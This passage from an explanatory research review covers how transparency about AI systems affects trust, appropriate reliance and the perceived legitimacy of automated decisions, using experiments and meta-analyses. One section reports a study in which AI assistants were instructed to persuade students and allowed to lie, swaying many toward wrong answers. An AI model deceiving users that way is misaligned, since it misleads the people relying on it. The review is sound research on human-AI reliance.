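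Another problem is that one of the four questions in the trust score was about understanding, which a good explanation should improve even if nobody trusts the system more. The explanation also described a procedure that made grades fairer. An equally clear account of a careless procedure might have lowered trust.

A newer experiment supports part of Kizilcec's idea. Yuan Sun and colleagues built a fake dating site, promised 227 single Americans five "top picks" each, and then gave them two, five or ten. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, people who got five trusted the site without an explanation, while those who got only two needed a detailed one to trust it. Explanations again mattered when people were disappointed, but this time more detail helped. This may be because Kizilcec's extra detail was about the learner's own bad result, whereas the dating site's was about how the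 algorithm worked.

### What does a correlation of 0.20 mean?

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. A correlation of 0 would mean the two have no consistent tendency to rise together, and 1 would mean they always rise in step.

Suppose we divide people into halves by how explainable their system is, and again by how much they trust it. With a correlation of 0.20, about 56% of the people with the more explainable systems would be in the more trusting half, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Differences in explainability account for about 4% (0.20²) of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

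The average also hides large differences. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results comes from real differences between them, not from chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation varies from setting to setting with a standard deviation of about 0.095. About 95% of settings would then fall within two standard deviations of the average:

$$0.196 \pm 2 \times 0.095 \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.39$$

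A lender therefore can't tell from the average whether explanations would do almost nothing for its customers' trust or make a noticeable difference.

Trust can depend more on who made a system than on an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it hardly affected them. They trusted the tool mainly because it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

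The 90 studies mostly concern systems other than generative AI, so the average may not apply to chatbots. A correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust, and a higher one wouldn't necessarily be better. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that interpretable models can also create distrust, because they let users judge whether a model deserves trust.

### Surveys find more trust than experiments do

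The type of study makes a large difference to the answer. For their *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to extract findings from 31,741 papers. The effect of transparency on trust was the most common relationship in the collection, with 121 claims from 116 papers. Nearly all of them came from two kinds of study:

| Kind of study | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect | Total |
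|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation, such as surveys | 94 | 7 | 2 | 103 |
| Controlled experiments | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Trust rose in 91% of the observational claims but in only 57% of the experimental ones.

These are counts of claims, so they don't show how much trust rises. A tiny rise counts as much as a large one, a study of 30 people counts as much as a study of 3,000, and one paper can contribute several claims. Some of the six experimental claims of "no effect" may come from experiments too small to detect one. The language model may also have misread some papers, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say experts should still check its work.

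They don't explain the gap, but a likely reason is that in a typical survey, the same person rates both how transparent a lender is and how much she trusts it. If she got her loan and liked the staff, she may rate both highly, even if transparency had nothing to do with her trust. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets an explanation, so satisfied customers are as likely to end up in one group as in the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what would happen if a lender started explaining its decisions.

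Most of this research relies on what people say about their trust. Researchers can also measure how far people move towards a system's advice. If someone gives an event a 25% chance, then raises her estimate to 40% after the AI predicts 50%, she has moved 15 of the 25 points, or 60% of the way. Knowledge at Wharton describes paid experiments that used this measure and found that making the AI interpretable had no significant effect.

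### Sharing personal data with a black box

Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, compared the two ends of the transparency scale. They told 240 people about an invented sleep-advice app. Some read that a human expert would process their data. Others read about an interpretable "white-box" AI, with a picture of a decision tree, or about a black-box AI, with a picture of a neural network. All of them then rated how willing they would be to share different kinds of personal data, including details of their health and sex lives.

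| Average rating (1 to 7) | Human expert | White-box AI | Black-box AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How transparent it seemed | 5.41 | 5.19 | 3.92 |
| Willingness to share data | 5.85 | 5.82 | 6.02 |

People noticed that the black box was less transparent, but they were about as willing to give it their data. The small differences in willingness could easily be due to chance.

Asking people whether they would share private data comes closer to measuring trust, in the sense of accepting a risk, than Kizilcec's questions about fairness and accuracy. But the participants risked nothing by saying yes, because the app didn't exist. Their answers were also already near the top of the scale, which left little room for transparency to raise them. They read that the white-box AI was interpretable but didn't see its rules. People who can check a system for themselves might react differently.

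Transparency may also affect some people more than others. In the sleep-app experiment, people who trusted AI in general were more willing to share their data, and this link appeared stronger for the white box than for the black box. In an experiment described in *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms* (2025), however, people's dislike of AI had less effect on their trust in a company when the company was more transparent about its algorithm, especially if they cared about the issue at hand.

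One experiment therefore suggests that transparency mainly appeals to people who already trust AI, while the other suggests that it reassures sceptics. Rosenberger and colleagues measured general trust in AI only after describing the app, so the description may have influenced the answers. We don't yet know which group a company would win over by being more open.

### Can a system be too transparent?

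Transparency might help up to a point and then do harm, which would explain some of the mixed results. Ngo's *Balancing AI transparency* (2025) tested this idea in a web experiment with 491 people, who dealt with AI that detected fake news and AI that made recommendations on social media. According to a summary by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, people's intention to use AI rose with transparency at first and then fell. Trust and a feeling of certainty partly explained the link between transparency and intention.

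The curve describes people's intention to use AI, which isn't the same as trust. Someone may trust a system and still avoid it because its explanations take too long to read.

If trust follows a similar curve, an experiment that compares only two levels of transparency could find that trust rises, falls or barely changes, depending on which levels it compares. Among Kizilcec's disappointed learners, trust was 0.70 points higher with the medium message than with the low one, but 0.95 points lower with the high message than with the medium one. A researcher who tested only the low and high messages would have found a drop of 0.25, which she might reasonably have dismissed as chance.

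This gives some support to the Court of Justice's ruling that an explanation must be concise. But a lender can't learn from Kizilcec or Ngo how much information is too much.

### Do explanations win over doctors?

Explanations also have mixed effects on doctors' trust in AI. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found only ten studies that had measured the effect on practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five of them and made no significant difference in three. In the other two, the result depended on the type of explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some were very small, including one with two doctors and another with ten.

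The way researchers ask about trust also seems to matter. In a study of software for examining tissue samples, 70% of participants agreed that explanations had increased their trust. In another study, 223 doctors saw X-rays with and without annotations explaining the advice. The annotations helped doctors who weren't radiologists diagnose more accurately, but had no meaningful effect on any of the doctors' confidence. People may say that an explanation reassured them even when a comparison would show little change.

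An explanation also can't help if nobody reads it. In research on prescribing software, clinicians skipped explanations they found long, redundant or irrelevant to the case. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand.

Rosenbacke's review leaves out newer experiments because its search ended in March 2023. In one, with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found that explanations made AI advice more persuasive, whether the advice was right or wrong.

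### When people admit to using AI

A loan officer who uses ChatGPT to write to an applicant can disclose this without explaining how ChatGPT works. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of disclosure, covering work from communication and data analysis to art. Disclosing AI use consistently lowered participants' trust in the person or organisation. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants. Trust was 18% lower for companies that disclosed using AI in advertisements and 20% lower for graphic designers who disclosed using it.

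Different wording didn't remove the trust penalty for disclosing AI use, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The penalty was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology. But people who had used AI were trusted even less when someone else revealed it than when they disclosed it themselves.

These experiments measured trust in whoever used the AI, and the disclosure told participants that AI was involved, not how it worked. They therefore don't show that explaining an AI system makes people trust the system less. A lender might gain trust by publishing its loan formula, even if its staff lose some by admitting that a chatbot writes their letters.

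Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants then learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't seen the disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time. The same team repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

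Participants who learned that the director had used ChatGPT also thought his or her way of working was less typical, and saw the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think the unusual behaviour makes people question the director's commitment and sincerity. They measured these opinions but did not vary them one at a time, so the order remains a theory. A dismissal letter may also be an extreme case, because people expect a manager to take personal care over it. When they asked 130 people about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate and 54 had none.

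### Do other researchers find the same penalty?

Independent teams have found similar effects. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped with it. They rated the writing, though, not their trust in the author. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a clear "AI penalty" for messages that AI wrote or helped write. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which labels didn't change how much people trusted the quality of a text, but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working.

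*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), however, describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure increased trust. When summaries of research papers had no disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure ended that speculation. Readers still gave the lowest ratings for quality and trust to summaries written entirely by AI, so disclosure helped most when a person had done much of the work.

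The penalty may also depend on the kind of content and the country. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews several of the studies and notes that disclosure lowered trust in news but had both positive and negative effects in advertising. All the participants in those studies came from the United States, the Netherlands or Britain, so it is unclear whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

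Trust seems to depend more on whether a text is labelled as AI-edited than on the writing itself. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people posts without saying whether AI had edited them. Readers trusted the edited posts as much as the originals, and guessed correctly which were which only 49% of the time. They gave higher trust ratings when the AI had been told to add an idea that wasn't in the original post, although nobody had checked whether the addition was true.

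Labels can also mislead. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research on news headlines in which readers seemed to take "AI-generated" to mean that AI had produced the whole article without human supervision. A journalist who used AI only to correct her grammar could therefore lose readers' trust over something she hadn't done. A more precise label might avoid this. People in focus groups have also asked for fuller information about substantial uses of AI.

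### The temptation to stay silent

If readers can't recognise AI writing but trust people less for admitting to it, people have a reason not to disclose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in a loan officer falls by 0.4 points if she discloses her AI use and by 0.8 if someone else exposes it. If *p* is the chance of exposure, staying silent lowers trust in her by 0.8*p* on average, so she does better by staying silent whenever *p* is below one half. The same reasoning applies with other numbers, as long as exposure is unlikely enough.

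Requiring people to disclose their use of AI doesn't solve this unless someone enforces the rule, because people who obey it lose trust while those who break it usually don't. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend strong enforcement of any such rule. They also suggest telling the public that using AI for the task is normal. That may reduce the loss of trust, but it could also make people less wary of careless uses of AI.

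The penalty might fade on its own as using AI becomes routine, if people distrust AI users partly because using AI seems unusual. But in the 2025 experiments, even frequent AI users trusted others less for disclosing that they had used it.

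## Does transparency help people rely on AI when they should?

Explaining an AI system's advice often makes people slightly more likely to follow it, but rarely helps them tell good advice from bad. Telling them promptly whether the advice was right seems to work better.

More trust is useful only when the system is reliable enough to justify it, so the better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It is usually the staff using the system who need this skill, not the applicants it assesses.

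Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision on 100 applications, and her software gives the right advice on 80 of them. These are invented results with and without an explanation of each recommendation:

| The software's advice | What the officer does | Final decision | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Correct | 70 | 74 |
| Right | Overrides it | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
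| Wrong | Follows it | Wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Correct | 14 | 6 |

With explanations, she follows the software 88 times instead of 76, so a survey would probably find that she trusts it more. But she accepts eight more pieces of bad advice and only four more pieces of good advice, so her correct decisions fall from 84 to 80, which is no better than the software would do without her.

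A rise in people's accuracy can be misleading. If the software is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often may improve their results, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to count how often people follow the software and how often they reject it, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Following more, but not more wisely

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photos and on the car's specifications, or both.

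| | Advice only | Advice, separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Decided correctly | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the most information made better decisions, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more often. Across all four groups, explanations made people more likely to accept right advice and had no clear effect on how often they overrode wrong advice. The separate verdicts made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, a higher rate than any group achieved.

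People followed the AI more when the separate verdicts matched, although the researchers had made sure that it was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't change people's decisions.

### Knowledge that only the person has

A loan officer may know something the software doesn't, for example that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tests whether seeing an AI's reasoning affects how well people use such knowledge.

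In a preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, then saw a language model's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the last 20, the participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this score.

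One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw brief reasoning (one line of argument), and a third saw extensive reasoning (three lines of argument that reached the same conclusion).

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the person knew the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
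| Gain in accuracy with the personality score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Every group agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but agreement fell less among people who saw its reasoning. These people also gained less accuracy from the extra score. This is worrying because the participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already made their own decisions. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning.

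But the loss was only two or three percentage points, and part of it may come from how Chen and colleagues measured it. They compared each group's accuracy on the last 20 candidates with its accuracy on the first 20. Seeing the reasoning had slightly improved decisions on the first 20, which left those groups less room to improve. Their smaller gains therefore don't prove that they made worse decisions on the last 20.

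The participants also weren't professional recruiters. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might trust their own knowledge more, but might also be more easily swayed by reasoning that uses their field's jargon.

### How much do explanations add to the advice?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate the average effect of explanations on people's performance. In each study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as sorting cases into two categories. Haag measured the effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by how much individuals typically varied.

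| People with explained AI advice compared with | Participants | Effect | Chance that a random person with explained advice is the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | About 64% |
| People with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | About 53% |

(The last column assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups.)

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice, and explaining it adds very little. Even the 0.09 may be too high. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, for instance because it was unclear how people had been assigned to groups. The effect was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, and the 0.05 could easily be chance. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

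No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. Explanations of what would have changed the result, such as "the lender would have approved you at a debt ratio of 33%", had an average effect of −0.02. Participants in these studies were trying to get the answer right, but such explanations may still be valuable to a refused applicant who wants to know what she can change or challenge.

The average also combines studies with quite different results. Because it measures only accuracy, it can't show whether people became more selective about which advice they followed.

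### Do people notice a clear model's mistakes?

Most of the studies Haag combined tested after-the-fact explanations of a model's advice. Full transparency might work better, because people could check the model's logic themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

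Some participants could see the model's formula, while the model was a black box to others. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

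The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have spotted the problem, but in the first two experiments their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw a black box.

This is probably because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the last experiment, the difference nearly disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price before seeing the model. A lender that shows its staff the loan formula could likewise warn them when an applicant is very unlike the past borrowers in its training data.

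Seeing a formula can also make people reject good advice. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) asked students which spare parts a company should stock. A simple rule always gave the best answer, but students who had read an explanation of the rule followed it less often than those who hadn't.

In a second experiment, people received identical sales forecasts, supposedly from either a simple or a complex method. Explaining the simple method made people use the forecasts less, and explaining the complex one made people use them more. They seem to have judged the advice partly by how sophisticated the method sounded. A lender's staff might likewise ignore an accurate two-factor formula because it looks too simple.

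### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

People can also judge an adviser by its record, if they can find out what it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, about a question the student was unsure of, it always disagreed with the student.

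In one experiment the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In another they didn't. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students who got feedback | Students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

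Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive to students as one that had always been right. They rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes, but followed it anyway. Even with feedback, most of them accepted its fifth answer.

In a third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the student had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to an assistant with a perfect record, and 21% gave in to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

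Trust in the assistants mostly started high and fell when people learned of mistakes. A good record added little trust, if any. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found something similar in a simulation where 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. The adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but people didn't trust the AI more after seeing it catch those mistakes.

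Jones and colleagues also compared having a conversation with the assistant to reading a message that only stated its answer. When the answer was wrong, 42% of students accepted it after a conversation, compared with 17% after the message. This matters for transparency because a chatbot's explanation of its advice is also an argument for following it.

However, the researchers had told these assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to be wrong on every question. Also, most of the participants were psychology students with nothing at stake.

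Having something at stake only partly reduces overreliance on AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people who could get AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without access to AI.

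### Which information does improve reliance?

The best evidence is for **feedback**, which shows people whether an assistant is reliable and can also teach them how to interpret its stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right. Their only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence, and they found out immediately whether each judgment was correct.

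With ordinary confidence scores, people correctly judged 62% of the AI's answers in the first ten rounds and 86% in the last ten. When the AI was overconfident, people improved from 55% to 87%, so they had learned to discount its confidence scores. People had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never learned to use the scores well.

Lenders can't easily give their staff such feedback, because borrowers may take years to default and refused applicants never get the chance to repay. A lender could instead train staff on old loans with known outcomes and show them the result after each decision.

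**Stated uncertainty** can help only if the person does better than the AI on the cases the AI marks as uncertain. Suppose the loan officer's software gets 80 of 100 applications right, and marks 60 of its recommendations as 90% certain and 40 as 65% certain. If these labels are accurate, it gets 54 of the 60 right and 26 of the 40. If the officer would get 30 of the 40 uncertain cases right on her own, she should decide those herself and follow the software on the other 60, which would give her 84 correct decisions. If she would get only 22 of the 40 right, the same strategy would give her 76, so she should follow the software every time.

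People often struggle with the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which this overlap kept decisions from improving. It also reports that hedged wording made people accept AI answers less often but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Some ways of showing a system's uncertainty can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the individual words the model was unsure about made people agree with it more. Showing uncertainty for each step of its argument made them less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check the facts elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

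Explaining why the AI is uncertain may not help either. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions whether the AI explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation.

**Error rates** help people judge how far to rely on a system in general, but don't show which of its recommendations are wrong. People also don't always act on them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They could have come close to that by copying its answers, but scored only 49.8% after seeing them and 48.8% after also reading its explanations, even though their confidence had risen. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people. The research on uncertainty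 also suggests that people respond more to the accuracy they observe than to an AI's stated confidence.

An overall error rate might be more useful if the lender broke it down by type of applicant. In the earlier example, the lender wrongly refused one group three times as often as another. An officer who knew this would have a reason to look again at the first group's refusals. None of these experiments tested such a breakdown.

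Sources look more promising than explanations, at least for chatbots. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike. Clickable sources made them more likely to rely on right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. The same review reports that explanations can reduce blind acceptance if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. By that standard, "high debt" is a weak explanation of a refusal. A link to the credit record is better because the officer can check whether the debt belongs to the right person.

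Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, an approach called "cognitive forcing". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to improve reliance, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive results, while several others had no effect or a negative one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people were best at judging whether an AI's work contained errors when a prompt made them examine its assumptions. Those who got "what if" questions did worst, below people who got no prompt.

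Such prompts take time and effort, so a lender might save them for applications that look unusual or where the software's predictions are least certain. For these, the officer could write down her own decision before seeing the recommendation. The participants corrected the apartment model's mistakes more successfully when they did this.

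## Does transparency make AI decisions by public bodies more legitimate?

When a public body gives reasons for an AI system's decision, people usually see the decision as fairer and trust the system more. Disclosing the system's inner workings seems to have less effect. But these findings concern perceived legitimacy, and people may accept decisions that a public body has no right to make.

Legitimacy matters more for a public body than for a private lender, because people who dislike one bank can try another but can't choose a different tax office. Governments can force people to comply, but doing so is expensive, so they rely on most people accepting decisions that go against them.

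### The case for giving reasons instead of code

In 2020 Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argued that a limited form of transparency can be enough for people to see a decision as legitimate. They distinguish between telling the public what an authority decided, why, and how it reached the decision. They recommend explaining the reasons for a decision ("transparency in rationale") over opening up the whole process ("transparency in process").

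One of their examples comes from the British comedy series *Little Britain*, in which an official types in a claimant's details and says, "Computer says no." The claimant expects a reason, but the scene would become more absurd if the official turned the screen around to show her a mass of decision trees she couldn't understand.

Full transparency, as they define it, would cover setting the system's goals, building it and using it. The public would get the discussions of officials and programmers, the training and test data, the source code and records of how officials use the system. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht consider four arguments for publishing all this and reject each of them:

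1. Officials may behave better if they know the public is watching. But they may also stop asking questions that sound stupid, find it harder to change their minds and care more about avoiding blame than solving the problem.
2. People may understand decisions better. But the relevant facts would be buried in more material than anyone could read.
3. People may feel more in control. But some will suspect that the government is hiding the "real code", and others will feel less in control once they see how little of it they can follow.
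4. People may value openness for its own sake. But real decision-making is messy, and seeing it may disappoint them.

They also think that code simple enough for the public to understand would be easier to game and would lead to worse decisions.

A short justification could avoid most of these problems. Suppose a state loan fund uses the two-factor formula and refuses the applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and one missed payment. The fund could tell her in its letter that it refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 30%, that hers is 35% because of her debts and the missed payment, and which official will hear her appeal. She could then contest the decision without reading any code. Officials who know they must give reasons also have an incentive to think the decision through, and they can still argue freely in private. And giving reasons shows respect, which may help people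 accept a decision that goes against them.

The argument about too much information is strongest against publishing the minutes of every meeting or the weights of a huge model, and much weaker against publishing a short rule. The restated loan rule, with its 20 points for each missed payment, would give every applicant the whole decision logic and is at most as long as a justification. Too much information is a problem mainly when people can't follow the logic they are given.

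De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht don't oppose giving auditors and researchers access to the code. They admit that their analysis rests on many "assumptions and guesses", so it needs testing.

### Opening the algorithm or explaining the decision

Most relevant experiments measure trust or fairness, which are related to perceived legitimacy but distinct from it. A citizen may trust a loan fund to calculate correctly and still think a machine has no right to judge her.

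*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) distinguished whether an algorithm is accessible from whether someone explains its decision, two things that "transparency" often combines. Participants read about either a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects weren't consistent across the two situations.

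According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues repeated *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* and found that explanation again increased trust, but this time access mattered too. The catalogue records the outcome as "mixed". The evidence that explanation increases trust is therefore fairly good, but it is too early to say that people don't care about access.

Research on human regulators also gives only partial support to the idea that reasons matter most. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2021) covered three Dutch agencies that supervise financial markets, education and health care. Being open about decisions increased trust in two of the three, and giving the reasons had a stronger effect only for the education inspectorate.

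### Which reasons make a refusal seem fair?

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge decisions in three invented cases. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applied for a master's degree. Some participants saw decisions signed by a person, and others read that the process was fully automated. The decisions came with one of four kinds of reason or none.

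Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average across all three cases, with the daycare letter as an example.

| Reason given to the mother | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: the authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
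| General: places depend on the capacity of the centres she chose | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Specific: the centres she chose are full | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| What would have changed the result: choosing centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones whatever reason was given for the decision. But the gap was about 0.2 points when the reason concerned the individual case, compared with more than 0.4 otherwise. By the study's estimates, an automated decision with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason. Public bodies may therefore improve perceived fairness more by giving specific reasons than by having a human make the decision.

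Some of this effect may come from the particular reasons given. "The centres are full" is a good excuse, because an authority can't hand out places that don't exist. A specific but petty reason, such as a form that arrived an hour late, might have a much smaller effect. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and a mother who needs the place may be harder to satisfy.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on police recommendations to citizens. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that included specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted. Across both experiments, explanations of any kind increased trust, including trust shown in people's behavior. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain,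 regardless of what the explanation says.

### When transparency made no overall difference

*Transparency Fallacy* (2025) compared three kinds of transparency with none on a simulated platform for online workers. An algorithm supposedly assigned small tasks to 234 people. One group saw how long each task would take and how many points it earned, another read how the algorithm assigned tasks, and a third got both.

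| What the workers saw | Overall fairness (1 to 7) | Fairness of rewards (1 to 5) | Fairness of information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.76 | 3.48 | 3.17 |
| Time and points | 4.86 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| How the algorithm assigned tasks | 4.87 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

The small differences in overall fairness could easily be chance. Showing the points made the rewards seem fairer, but explaining the algorithm on its own had almost no effect, even on how fair people found the information they got. In an earlier check, people rated all three versions as more transparent than the version with no information, so the differences in transparency were noticeable.

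Many workers assumed that the algorithm was fair. Some of those who knew nothing about it said they had no reason to think it was unfair.

This is consistent with the German results. The mother in the daycare case received bad news and a reason for it, whereas the platform workers got tasks and a general description of how the algorithm chose them. As Kizilcec argued about students' grades, people who get what they expected have little reason to examine the procedure. The platform study also had fewer participants than the 280 its planners calculated they needed, so it could have missed a small effect. A private platform doesn't exercise public authority, so a worker may accept from it what she wouldn't accept from a welfare office.

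### Legitimate in whose eyes?

Average public opinion can hide the views of the people an AI system affects most. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to speed up decisions on benefits with some loss of accuracy. The public as a whole generally tolerated a modest loss, but people who claimed benefits were less willing to accept AI.

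The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that people who didn't claim benefits overestimated how much claimants trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them to judge it accurately. A hypothetical right of appeal increased claimants' trust only slightly and didn't overcome their basic opposition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten claims benefits, and that 30% of claimants and 70% of everyone else accept an automated system that decides claims. A national survey would then find 66% support. The government could report that most citizens consider the system legitimate, although most claimants do not.

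The appeal result also fits poorly with the view of de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, who expect reasons and a clear route to appeal to help people accept decisions that go against them. The survey doesn't refute this view, since an imagined right of appeal is weaker than a real one that has helped someone. But it suggests that some people object to the use of AI itself, which a better letter won't change.

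### When people accept what they should reject

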